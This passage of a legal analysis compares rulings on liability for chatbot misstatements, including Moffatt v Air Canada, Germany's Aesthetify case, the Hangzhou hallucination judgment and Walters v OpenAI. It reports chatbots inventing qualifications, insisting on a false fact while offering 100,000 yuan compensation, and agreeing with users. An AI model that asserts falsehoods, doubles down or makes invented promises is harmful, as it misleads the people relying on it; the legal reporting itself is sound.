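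The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, takes a similar position. It would not apply the employee rule to an AI tool, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. But a company can still be liable for a chatbot's misstatement if it was made on the company's behalf or the company adopted it, according to another law firm, A&O Shearman.

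Air Canada's attempt to deny responsibility for the chatbot might have counted against the airline. Enman-Beech asked whether this denial implied that Air Canada did not believe the chatbot's statements, which would bring the case close to fraud. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because a position a company adopts after a dispute arises is poor evidence of what anyone believed when the customer booked.

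### Working out the damages

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. He measured the loss as the difference between the price paid and the market value, which he took to be the bereavement fare. Air Canada knew the fare but gave no figure, so he accepted the C$380 that Moffatt had heard over the phone. He then added to that figure the taxes and charges that the cheaper tickets would also have carried.

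| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base fare paid | C$695.00 | C$681.00 | C$1,376.00 |
| Fixed charges | C$62.12 | C$67.12 | C$129.24 |
| Sales tax paid | C$37.86 | C$97.26 | C$135.12 |
| **Total paid** | C$794.98 | C$845.38 | C$1,640.36 |
| Bereavement fare | C$380.00 | C$380.00 | C$760.00 |
| Fixed charges | C$62.12 | C$67.12 | C$129.24 |
| Sales tax on the lower fare | C$22.11 | C$58.13 | C$80.24 |
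| **Total owed** | C$464.23 | C$505.25 | C$969.48 |
| **Difference** | C$330.75 | C$340.13 | C$670.88 |

The award of C$650.88 appears to be C$20 short. Rivers gave the total paid as C$1,630.36, which is C$10 too low, and the reduced cost of the outward flight as C$474.23, which is C$10 too high. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the order to C$812.02.

The measure of damages is also open to question. If Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare, then without the chatbot's mistake there might have been no trip. Paying the difference in fares fulfils the chatbot's promise, which is normally a contract remedy. Enman-Beech suggests a better justification: the chatbot's answer led Moffatt to book without applying for the reduced fare first. A correct answer would have prompted an earlier application, and Moffatt would have paid the lower price.

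### Negligence or strict liability?

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care because it had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. These reasons support the finding that Moffatt was entitled to rely on the chatbot's answer, but they don't identify anything Air Canada did carelessly, such as skipping a test or failing to update the chatbot when the policy changed.

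Sookman makes this criticism, regretting that the tribunal did not say more about why the airline was negligent. He suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, to show that the answer was wrong but not careless. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the case with a German ruling that reached a similar result without fault. The law firm thinks the two may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots tell customers on company websites, which would mean that a company's precautions are no defence.

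The best reply is that the deployer holds the evidence. A passenger can take a screenshot of a wrong answer but cannot see the test results or the instructions behind it. Rivers openly reasoned this way when he assessed the fare, assuming that Air Canada had produced no figure of its own because none would have helped it. He did not say he was drawing the same inference about care, but he could have. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted in *Fontaine v British Columbia* (1998) that a judge can infer negligence from circumstantial evidence, and a defendant who then offers no answer is likely to lose.

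The circumstances did suggest carelessness. Air Canada had published the correct policy, and the chatbot linked to it while contradicting it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring AI losses, identifies the weakness as the lack of any authoritative connection between the chatbot's output and the correct source. These facts make the finding of negligence defensible, though Rivers gives little explanation for it.

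The outcome for a more careful company is less certain. Suppose the sofa shop gave its chatbot the current returns policy, tested it on 5,000 questions about returns and corrected the errors it found, but a buyer still received a rare wrong answer. The shop would have a fair chance of winning if the law required only reasonable care, but it would lose if it were responsible for all the information on its website. Rivers stated both standards, and Air Canada's silence meant that he never had to choose between them. The shop would also need records to prove its precautions. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* warns that a company may believe it has a chatbot under control and still lack the evidence to support a claim.

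English law already puts the burden of proof on the business in many of these cases. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business that induces a contract by a false statement must pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement. A deployer could struggle to prove this, however good its testing, because nobody at the sofa shop believed that customers had 60 days. Hoyle also points to section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which can make a trader's statement about a service a term of the contract. A passenger relying on that section would not need to show that the trader was careless.

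The case also did not settle what effect a warning about the chatbot's accuracy would have. The law firm Cassels considers Air Canada's failure to include one a key factor in its defeat, but Rivers did not mention disclaimers. The airline relied on its tariff, the document containing its conditions of carriage, but it did not file the relevant part, so he rejected that defence for lack of proof. A warning would probably matter most to whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, though the company would still have invited the customer to ask the chatbot. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, Sookman asks whether a customer who knows that AI systems make mistakes can reasonably rely on one.

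### A small claim about an older chatbot

The tribunal hears most small claims in the province worth up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind any court. Daly notes that parties there generally appear without lawyers, and an employee represented Air Canada. Steve Hedley, who started the email discussion, called Moffatt a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

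Higher courts may get few chances to improve on this decision. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel suggests that claims over a chatbot's negligent misstatement may be impractical to litigate in England. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover C$650. Cheap tribunals are therefore important to consumers, even if their decisions carry little weight as precedent.

The more serious limit is that the chatbot may not have used generative AI. Rivers had no information about what kind of chatbot it was, but an Air Canada spokesperson later told National Magazine that the airline had developed it before generative AI was available, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may have matched questions to answers that staff had written in advance. If so, the sentence about 90 days was a person's drafting mistake, like an error on a web page, rather than a hallucination.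 Carelessness would also be easier to infer, because someone at the airline could have found the mistake by reading the prewritten answers, which a language model doesn't have.

A newer chatbot would often bring a second company into the case. Lenczner Slaght's *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024) imagines Air Canada making a claim against the supplier of its chatbot platform. The supplier would reply that the airline had trained the chatbot badly, and both sides would have to produce evidence about how it learned to give the wrong answer. Moffatt might then want to sue the supplier as well. The law firm notes that Ontario courts had not decided whether such a supplier owes a duty of care to its customers' customers. (A Chinese court has since ruled in favour of a developer that a user sued directly.)

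### A similar claim in the United States

In June 2026 DLA Piper wrote that no similar case appeared to have been decided in the United States. An American passenger suing under Section 552 of the Restatement would have some advantages, because the airline supplies fare information in the course of its business and the loss is financial. The passenger could also use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, to learn how the airline had tested its chatbot, but this would cost far more than the refund.

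The passenger would then have to argue that flying to a funeral is a "business transaction". The link in the chatbot's answer would hurt the passenger's case more than it did in Canada, because Section 552A of the Restatement bars recovery by someone who was negligent in relying on the information. An airline would argue that a careful customer would have clicked the link. States that compare the two sides' fault might reduce the damages instead of barring recovery.

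Section 552B limits damages to what claimants lost by relying on the statement, excluding the benefit of the bargain they thought they had made. A passenger who paid the full fare received a seat worth the full fare, so the airline could argue that there was no loss. The passenger would need Enman-Beech's argument that a truthful answer would have led them to apply earlier and get a cheaper ticket.

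Airlines have a further defence in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which overrides state laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v Wolens* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the Act blocked claims under the Illinois consumer fraud statute, but not claims that the airline had broken its own contract. A passenger misled about fares would therefore be safer arguing that the chatbot's answer became part of the contract. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an American article on AI customer service, favours a similar approach, using apparent authority to hold companies to their chatbots' promises. This would avoid the dispute over care, but a court would have to overcome the Restatement's view that a computer program cannot be an agent.

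A promise must also be definite enough to enforce. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) reports a California federal court's decision in *Smith v. Substack*. Smith had complained to Substack, a publishing platform, about unflattering posts on a blog it hosted. Substack's support chatbot told him, "Yes, we respond to all complaints." Substack never replied, and Smith sued for promissory estoppel, a claim that can hold someone to a promise that led another person to rely on it.

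Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed the claim because the chatbot's answers did not specify how or when Substack would respond, and Smith had not shown that he gave up anything substantial in reliance on them. The judge did not reject the claim because the promise came from software. Moffatt's facts were stronger on both points, since Air Canada's chatbot specified a form and a deadline, and Moffatt spent more than C$1,600.

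Physical injury falls under different rules. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) notes that courts have sometimes allowed negligent misrepresentation claims for personal injury. In one California case, a student sexually assaulted by a school administrator was able to sue the administrator's former employers, who had recommended him. Someone made ill by a chatbot's false medical advice might rely on those cases instead of Section 552.

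The "business transactions" requirement would be less of an obstacle in a California business owner's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), the owner relied on defective confidentiality agreements and other inaccurate guidance from ChatGPT. The suit also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how reliable ChatGPT is for legal and business advice, so the owner may be able to base part of the case on statements that people at the company wrote.

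## Misleading practices without fault: the Aesthetify chatbot in Germany

Moffatt won because the tribunal found Air Canada careless. The German Act against Unfair Competition, which implements the EU directive on unfair practices, does not require carelessness. In May 2026 a German consumer organisation won a case under this Act over false answers given by the chatbot of Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen that offers Botox injections, laser treatments and other beauty procedures (Higher Regional Court of Hamm, case 4 UKl 3/25).

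### Three questions about two doctors

Aesthetify's managing directors are doctors who call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". They are social media personalities with their own reality show, according to DLA Piper. Neither holds the title of *Facharzt* (specialist), which requires completing recognised further training in one field and passing an examination.

On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about Rick and Nick's qualifications. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked only whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. All three answers were false, and the second and third titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

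The company said that a contractor, Curia Consulting, had built the chatbot and given it only Aesthetify's own material, such as website text and answers to common questions. The consumer organisation did not accept this account, but both sides agreed that the material contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications. The website did advertise some of the company's other current and former doctors as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The chatbot may have applied a colleague's title to the directors, but nobody established how the error arose.

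The consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once and then had it changed. The changes were a prompt instruction to answer neutrally if a question contained the word "Facharzt" and a keyword filter that kept the word out of its answers. They stopped the error. The company admitted that the answers had been wrong and blamed a technical oversight, but it would neither promise to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims nor pay €260 towards the cost of the letter. The organisation then sued.

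### An answer that nobody decided to give

Aesthetify's main defence was that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct. The German statute covers a person's "conduct" that is directly connected with selling goods or services. The company argued that the chatbot had produced its answers from statistical probabilities, so they did not result from a human decision.

The court replied that conduct includes the use of technical tools. It relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a legal publisher whose website generated contracts by asking users questions and assembling stored blocks of text. Betriebs-Berater's *BGH* (2021) reports that the Federal Court of Justice decided the publisher was not providing an unauthorised legal service, because it was not working on any user's individual case. But the judges also treated the creation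 of each contract as the publisher's own activity, although no employee took part in it. The Hamm court applied this reasoning about the publisher's own activity to the chatbot. Aesthetify and its contractor had decided to put the chatbot on the website and had chosen how to set it up, and the court considered that enough human decision-making.

The court acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. People had written the publisher's blocks of text in advance, so the publisher could have read every clause before a customer saw it, whereas the chatbot's sentence about plastic surgery did not exist until someone asked the question. The court thought this made no difference, because both programs handled each request without human help and the chatbot also drew on material the company had supplied. The second reason is not very convincing here, because that material did not contain the false claim.

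### Control over an autonomous system

The court's better argument was about control. Aesthetify said that the chatbot was largely autonomous and that no one directed or checked its individual answers. It added that nobody could tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these.

The court was willing to assume that Aesthetify had played no part in the individual answers. But the company could still set the chatbot's limits, as it showed by easily fixing the error. The court therefore saw the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with patients, over which the company had sufficient control. It did not matter that outsiders could not follow how the system reached an answer. The law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* summarises the test as whether the business is responsible for the tool and has enough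 influence over it.

The repair proves less than the court suggested, because Aesthetify made it after receiving a warning letter that identified exactly which claim to block. After the first complaint, the sofa shop could likewise stop its chatbot from mentioning 60 days, but it could not list every wrong number in advance. Banning one word is also a crude solution, since it may stop Aesthetify's chatbot from truthfully telling patients that a colleague is a specialist.

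These objections would matter more if the court had required control over each sentence. It required only influence over the system, which a deployer nearly always has because it can at least switch the chatbot off. US courts might accept the same evidence of control. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them, but allows them as proof of control if the defendant disputes having it.

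Control does not lead to the same result in every area of law. Three weeks after the Hamm judgment, a Berlin court decided a dispute between a perfume company and a search engine operator. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) identifies the operator as Google. Google's AI-written summaries had named the company's perfumes and listed cheap imitations of them. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) found that Google had not used the trade marks itself. The court reasoned that Google had no decisive influence over the content of the summaries, which depended on what other websites had published, and that nothing suggested it favoured its advertisers.

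Google could presumably block the name of a perfume as easily as Aesthetify blocked "Facharzt", but the Berlin judges were applying trade mark law, under which a company infringes a mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. They thought an ordinary user would recognise the summaries as a new form of search result and would not connect Google with the perfumes. They also rejected a claim under the Act against Unfair Competition, because Google and the claimant were not competitors and Google had promoted the imitations only as a side effect of running a search engine. Aesthetify's chatbot, by contrast, described the company's own doctors and offered appointments with them.

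A few days before the Berlin decision, a Munich court ruled against Google in a case about a publisher's reputation. An AI-written summary had linked the publisher to scams and subscription traps, and some of its statements appeared in none of the websites it cited. The court treated the summary as Google's own content. SKW Schwarz argues that the two rulings do not necessarily contradict each other, because the Berlin summaries stayed close to their sources. The firm concludes that the further an answer moves from its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own. By that reasoning, Aesthetify's invented titles would count as the company's own content.

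### Could the company have foreseen the error?

Aesthetify also argued that it had no reason to expect these false answers and therefore no duty to prevent them. It relied on German rules for businesses that create a serious risk of someone else breaking the law. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, must take reasonable steps against unlawful offers by its sellers, but it is not automatically liable for every such offer.

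The court held that these rules did not apply because the marketplace's sellers are separate people or companies that a claimant can sue, whereas the chatbot was one of Aesthetify's own tools. The company had therefore broken the law itself and could not treat the chatbot as a third party whose statements it merely passed on.

Finally, the company relied on a 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling on a search engine's autocomplete function. Under that ruling, the operator was liable for suggestions that violated someone's personality rights only if it had failed in a duty to check. The Hamm judges replied that this kind of secondary liability no longer exists in German unfair competition law.

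The court then found that Aesthetify would lose even if it were right about the rules. People choosing a doctor for a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know about specialist qualifications, especially after years of media reports on botched operations. Aesthetify knew this, because it advertised the titles of its other doctors. It first denied doing so, then conceded the point eight days before the hearing. The law also sets strict standards for businesses in health care. The court concluded that the company or its contractor should have realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer to such a predictable question. The later repair was easy, so it would have been reasonable to make it before launch. Aesthetify could not shift the blame to Curia Consulting, because the Act makes a business responsible for its contractors.

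Unlike the Moffatt decision, this alternative finding identifies something specific that the company failed to do. It also makes the case a poor test of how the law treats a careful business, because Aesthetify would have lost under either approach. A clinic whose chatbot invented an answer to an obscure question could argue that its error was much harder to predict.

The court did not decide what should happen if a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. It found that the three questions in this case were not leading. Other cases will be less clear. A customer might ask the sofa shop's chatbot, "I have 60 days to return this, right?" Denying her protection because of her phrasing would be harsh, since the question is a natural one and language models tend to agree with their users. Someone who orders the chatbot to agree with everything, and then asks whether the sofa costs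 €1, deserves less sympathy because he knows the answer is unreliable.

### Two European rulings on honest mistakes

Even a careful clinic would struggle to avoid an injunction, because a practice can be misleading under EU law without anyone being at fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, established this in two cases about human mistakes.

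The trader in the CJEU's *CHS Tour Services GmbH contre Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013) had taken great care. Team4 Travel, an agency in Innsbruck, sold skiing holidays to British school groups. Its brochure for winter 2012 described some hotels as "exclusive", meaning that no other tour operator could offer them on the dates shown. Before signing contracts with the hotels, Team4's director had asked whether other operators had already reserved rooms and made sure there would be no space for another group. Under the contracts, the hotels could not release Team4's rooms without its written consent and faced penalties for breach.

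The hotels broke their contracts with Team4 and let a rival agency, CHS, reserve rooms for the same dates. Team4 did not know this when it sent out the brochure. CHS asked for an order to stop Team4 using the word "exclusive". The first Austrian court refused because Team4's earlier, binding contracts with the hotels supported the claim. The appeal court also refused, but on the ground that Team4 had shown professional diligence. Article 5 of the directive mentions diligence in its general ban on unfair practices, so the appeal court's reasoning had some basis in the text. Austria's Supreme Court also leaned towards this view, but referred the question to the CJEU.

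The CJEU held that diligence is irrelevant once a practice meets the conditions for a misleading action in Article 6. Those conditions concern the consumer who receives the information, while diligence concerns the trader. The court added that the special rules on misleading practices would have no practical purpose if a claimant also had to meet the conditions of the general ban.

In Europe, the careful sofa shop's tests of its chatbot on 5,000 questions would therefore be no defence to an order to stop. Team4 had also done what a sensible business would do before it published a false statement.

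The second case, the CJEU's *UPC Magyarország* (2015), was about a single wrong answer. Mr Szabó, a Hungarian cable television customer, wanted to cancel his subscription at the end of the period he had paid for, and asked UPC when that was. UPC told him 10 February 2011. The correct date was 10 January, and someone had apparently typed a 2 instead of a 1. Mr Szabó cancelled from the February date, and UPC billed him another 5,243 forints for a period when he was also paying a new provider. Hungary's consumer protection authority fined UPC 25,000 forints.

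A Budapest court cancelled the fine. It thought that one clerical error affecting one customer was not a "practice", that UPC had not meant to mislead him, and that he could have found the right date elsewhere. The CJEU rejected all of these arguments:

- The directive sets no minimum number of incidents or victims. If it did, consumers would have to prove that a company had misled other people too, which is very hard to do.
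- It is "entirely irrelevant" that the error was unintentional.
- It is also irrelevant that the customer could have obtained the correct information himself, because the directive assumes that consumers know less than traders.
- The small size of the loss makes no difference.

This ruling leaves companies little room to argue in the EU that a hallucination was just an isolated glitch. Air Canada's defence that the correct policy was one click away would also have fared badly. Neither CJEU case deals with attribution, however, because people wrote the brochure and the letter, and nobody doubted whose statements they were. The Hamm court had to settle attribution itself, and it pointed out that the directive's definition of a commercial practice is wide enough to include a chatbot's answers.

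### Do customers already distrust chatbots?

Aesthetify's remaining defence was that the false answers were unlikely to affect anyone's decisions, so they did not meet the last condition for a misleading action. It argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told, and that patients would also look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were accurate.

The court found no basis for assuming that consumers are so sceptical. It thought many of them place particular trust in a computer's answer because they see machines as less prone to error than people. It added that if customers distrusted chatbots, Aesthetify would hardly have chosen one to communicate with them.

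The judges cited no survey or experiment for this. German judges may rely on their own experience if they belong to the relevant audience, as they did here to decide how patients understand the word "Facharzt". Their experience is a weaker guide to how much other people trust a new technology. The remark about Aesthetify's motives doesn't prove much either, since a company may install a chatbot because it is cheaper than a receptionist. Experiments on whether warnings work, discussed later with the Italian cases, offer better evidence.

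Even so, the court was probably right to reject the defence. A company that puts a chatbot on its website invites customers to use the answers, and Aesthetify's chatbot followed each false answer with an offer of an appointment. A patient could have accepted the offer without opening the doctors' profiles. A defence based on public distrust would also give the most protection to companies with the least reliable chatbots. Aesthetify's point about the profiles is close to UPC's argument that Mr Szabó could have checked the date, which the CJEU had already rejected.

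### The injunction and the appeal

The court prohibited Aesthetify from using any of the three titles for its directors. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the managing directors. The company also had to pay the €260 for the warning letter, with interest, and the costs of the case.

Aesthetify had fixed the chatbot more than a year before the judgment, but this did not help the company because German courts presume that a business that has broken the unfair competition rules may do so again. A business usually rebuts this presumption by signing an undertaking with a penalty, which Aesthetify had refused to do. A deployer that receives a justified warning letter about a hallucination therefore has to make a binding promise about a system whose answers it cannot fully predict. Härting calls this risk unpredictable, because a business will often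 learn of a violation only after it has happened.

Fault becomes relevant again at the next stage, because the fines apply only to culpable breaches. Aesthetify could defend itself if a false title got through a properly designed filter. The CJEU likewise allows national authorities to consider intent, frequency and harm when they set a penalty. A careful testing programme is therefore more likely to help a company at this stage than in the original lawsuit.

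The injunction does not compensate patients. The consumer organisation did not claim damages for anyone, and it did not have to find anyone who had booked a treatment because of the false answers. Since May 2022 German consumers have been able to claim damages for misleading practices themselves, but only if the business acted intentionally or negligently. The directive left the German legislature free to impose this condition. A patient who paid for an injection because she thought Dr. Nick was a specialist would have to prove negligence, as Moffatt did. The court's finding that Aesthetify could have prevented the error would help her, but she would also have to show what the false title had cost her.

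DLA Piper explains that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS. The Federal Court of Justice had apparently still not ruled in November, when *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a German article on insurance brokers' liability, cited the Hamm decision as the authority.

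The CJEU may also rule on whether a chatbot's answer is its deployer's commercial practice. "Commercial practice" is a term of EU law, and a country's highest court must normally refer a question about such a term to the CJEU if the answer is not already clear. A CJEU ruling would apply throughout the EU, whereas the Hamm judgment does not bind other courts even in Germany.

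## Suing the maker of a general chatbot: the Hangzhou ruling

Air Canada and Aesthetify deployed chatbots that gave false answers about the companies' own fares and doctors. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything, and its developer often knows no more about the subject than the user does. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, dismissed a user's claim in China's first judgment on a developer's liability for a hallucination.

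### The offer of 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025 a user surnamed Liang, whose sibling was applying to college, asked a chatbot app about a vocational college in Yunnan, and it gave him false information about one of the college's campuses. Huanqiu's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he called the chatbot a liar and said that no such campus existed. The chatbot insisted that the campus was real, and wrote that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong and that he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he gave it the college's official admissions information.

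Liang sued there on 25 July, claiming 9,999 yuan from the developer. He argued that the answer had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation.

Song and Wang (2026), in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, date the judgment to December 2025 and cite a notice that the court published on 29 December. According to the notice's title, the judgment had already taken effect, which rules out the January 2026 date given by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. The later date probably comes from the national press, which covered the case in late January.

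### Did the promise bind the company?

Under China's Civil Code, only people, legal entities such as companies, and unincorporated organisations can express a legally binding intention. Software is none of these, so the chatbot could not make a promise of its own. The court also held that the promise was not the developer's. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) gives its four reasons:

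- An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot act as a company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The developer had not used the chatbot as a tool to set or convey its own intentions.
- Neither ordinary expectations nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the developer had agreed to honour whatever the chatbot wrote.

The first reason, that the chatbot has no legal personality, proves little on its own. A ticket machine has none either, but in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971) the English Court of Appeal treated a car park's owner as making an offer to motorists through one. The owner had installed the machine for that purpose, whereas the Hangzhou developer had released its chatbot to answer questions, and nobody would expect it to offer compensation.

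Liang's reliance was also unusually weak, because he already thought the chatbot was lying when it made the promise. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a more sympathetic example, in which a chatbot offered a Chinese security guard 100,000 yuan for the rights to his poetry and proposed a date for signing the contract. If he had believed the offer and given up his job, he could have shown a real loss, although a court might still have found his belief unreasonable.

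According to Huanqiu, a judge cautioned that an AI system's statements may still bind a company in settings such as customer service, where users have good reason to rely on them. The Hangzhou reasoning would therefore do little to help Air Canada, since Moffatt had asked the airline's own chatbot about its refunds.

### A service, not a product

Without a binding promise, Liang needed a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. If the chatbot was a product, he would have to show that a defect had caused him damage, but not that anyone was at fault. If it was a service, Article 1165 of the Civil Code required him to show fault.

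The court classified the chatbot as a service, the term China's regulations on generative AI also use. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and that inspectors have no workable standard for judging its quality. It also found that the information a chatbot produces is not usually highly dangerous, and that the developer cannot adequately foresee or control it. The court added that liability without fault could overburden developers and hold back the industry.

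The point about control is hard to reconcile with the Aesthetify judgment, where the German judges treated the company's repair of its chatbot as evidence of control. Huanqiu reports that the Hangzhou developer has also adjusted its model since the dispute to reduce hallucinations. But the German case was about stopping a misleading practice, whereas the Hangzhou court had to decide whether a company should pay damages.

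European product liability law would not have helped Liang much either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it does not cover purely financial loss, and its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, the CJEU held that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction.

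### What the developer had to do

Liang claimed a financial loss, not an injury to his body, property or reputation. The court therefore held that he could win only if the developer had breached a duty of care. It described three such duties and expected their content to change as the technology develops.

The strictest duty concerns content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao that a developer is at fault as soon as its system generates such content, whatever precautions it took. The developer does not have to guarantee that the system's other content is accurate.

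The developer must also warn users, in a prominent place, that answers may be wrong. Song and Wang explain that it must add a specific warning at the right moment for professional questions that affect someone's safety or property. The developer had put general notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) quotes one, which stated that the content was for reference only and that users should check it carefully.

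The third duty is to use industry-standard accuracy measures, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average. One such measure is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. The court expects more from services for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. This developer had used retrieval and other safeguards, and had completed the state-required security assessment and registration. The court concluded that the developer was not at fault.

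The market average may be a low standard. The same Zhejiang Fazhi Bao article cites a February 2025 Tsinghua report in which several popular models had hallucination rates above 19% on a factual test. A developer's model could match its competitors and still often be wrong, even if every developer could afford to do better.

The court's approach to warnings is also generous to developers. A notice asking users to check the answers is much less effective when the chatbot offers 100,000 yuan to back up its answer. The developer's best response is that Liang was not deceived.

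Chinese courts have been most lenient about accuracy. Ivy Liang contrasts the Hangzhou ruling with rulings about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, in which courts held AI platforms liable for helping users infringe copyright. The platforms had let users upload pictures of Ultraman to train models that produced lookalikes. She concludes that courts expect more of a company that has control over the infringement and profits from it.

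Liang would have lost even if the court had treated the chatbot as a product. He said that the false answer had made his family miss the chance to apply and that he had spent money checking facts and pursuing his claim, but he offered no evidence of these losses. The court also found that the answer had not substantially influenced the application. A claim by a user who had lost money would be a much better test of the court's views on fault. Other Chinese courts are free to disagree with those views, because a first-instance judgment does not bind them.

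### Walters v. OpenAI

The closest American ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, was about defamation, which means false statements that damage someone's reputation. It is only indirect guidance for a misled consumer, who would sue because they relied on a false statement, not because it described them. US defamation law also gives speakers extra protection because of the constitutional right to free speech.

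In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, it answered that it could not access the internet. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit involved neither Walters nor embezzlement. Riehl found within 90 minutes that the summary was false and never published it.

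Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds.

A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. The judge held, first, that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. OpenAI's terms of use warned about errors, ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link, and he knew from experience that it could produce what he called "flat-out fictional responses". He was also on the foundation's board and had a copy of the complaint.

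Few consumers know this much about the subject of their question. A court deciding whether an ordinary user reasonably relied on a chatbot could give the same warnings less weight. The FTC's test would depend on how reasonable consumers in general understood the answer. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that warnings will remain effective as people come to trust AI more. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, defamation suits over hallucinations have no future.

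The second ground was fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for its language model's mistakes however careful it was. She asked instead what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters had no evidence on this, and he did not challenge an OpenAI expert who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, based on those efforts and its warnings.

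Goldman observes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it. The Hangzhou test has the same weakness. A better-prepared claimant would identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take. For example, the law professor Eugene Volokh suggested in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that software could check whether a quotation in a model's answer appears anywhere in its sources.

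As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which means OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. This requirement is close to the scienter that Bonnie could not prove against the vending company. The judge found no actual malice because OpenAI had made efforts to prevent errors. Her third ground was that Walters had admitted suffering no damage.

### Do publishers have to check their facts?

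Judge Cason treated OpenAI as a kind of publisher, and American law imposes few duties of accuracy on publishers. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became severely ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book.

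The court, in an opinion by Judge Sneed, upheld the decision in Putnam's favour. Product liability law covers a book as a physical object, but not the ideas in it. The claims for negligence and negligent misrepresentation failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The court was concerned that such a duty would discourage publishers from spreading ideas. It also held that Putnam did not have to warn readers that it had not checked the text.

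*Winter* is weaker support for a chatbot developer than it first appears, because it did not decide what an author owes to readers. Putnam was passing on other people's words, and the mushroom pickers could at least consider suing the authors, whereas a chatbot's answer has no author other than the developer's own model. A developer could still argue that a chatbot, like an encyclopedia, informs the public about many subjects, and that the threat of lawsuits would lead to fewer and more guarded answers.

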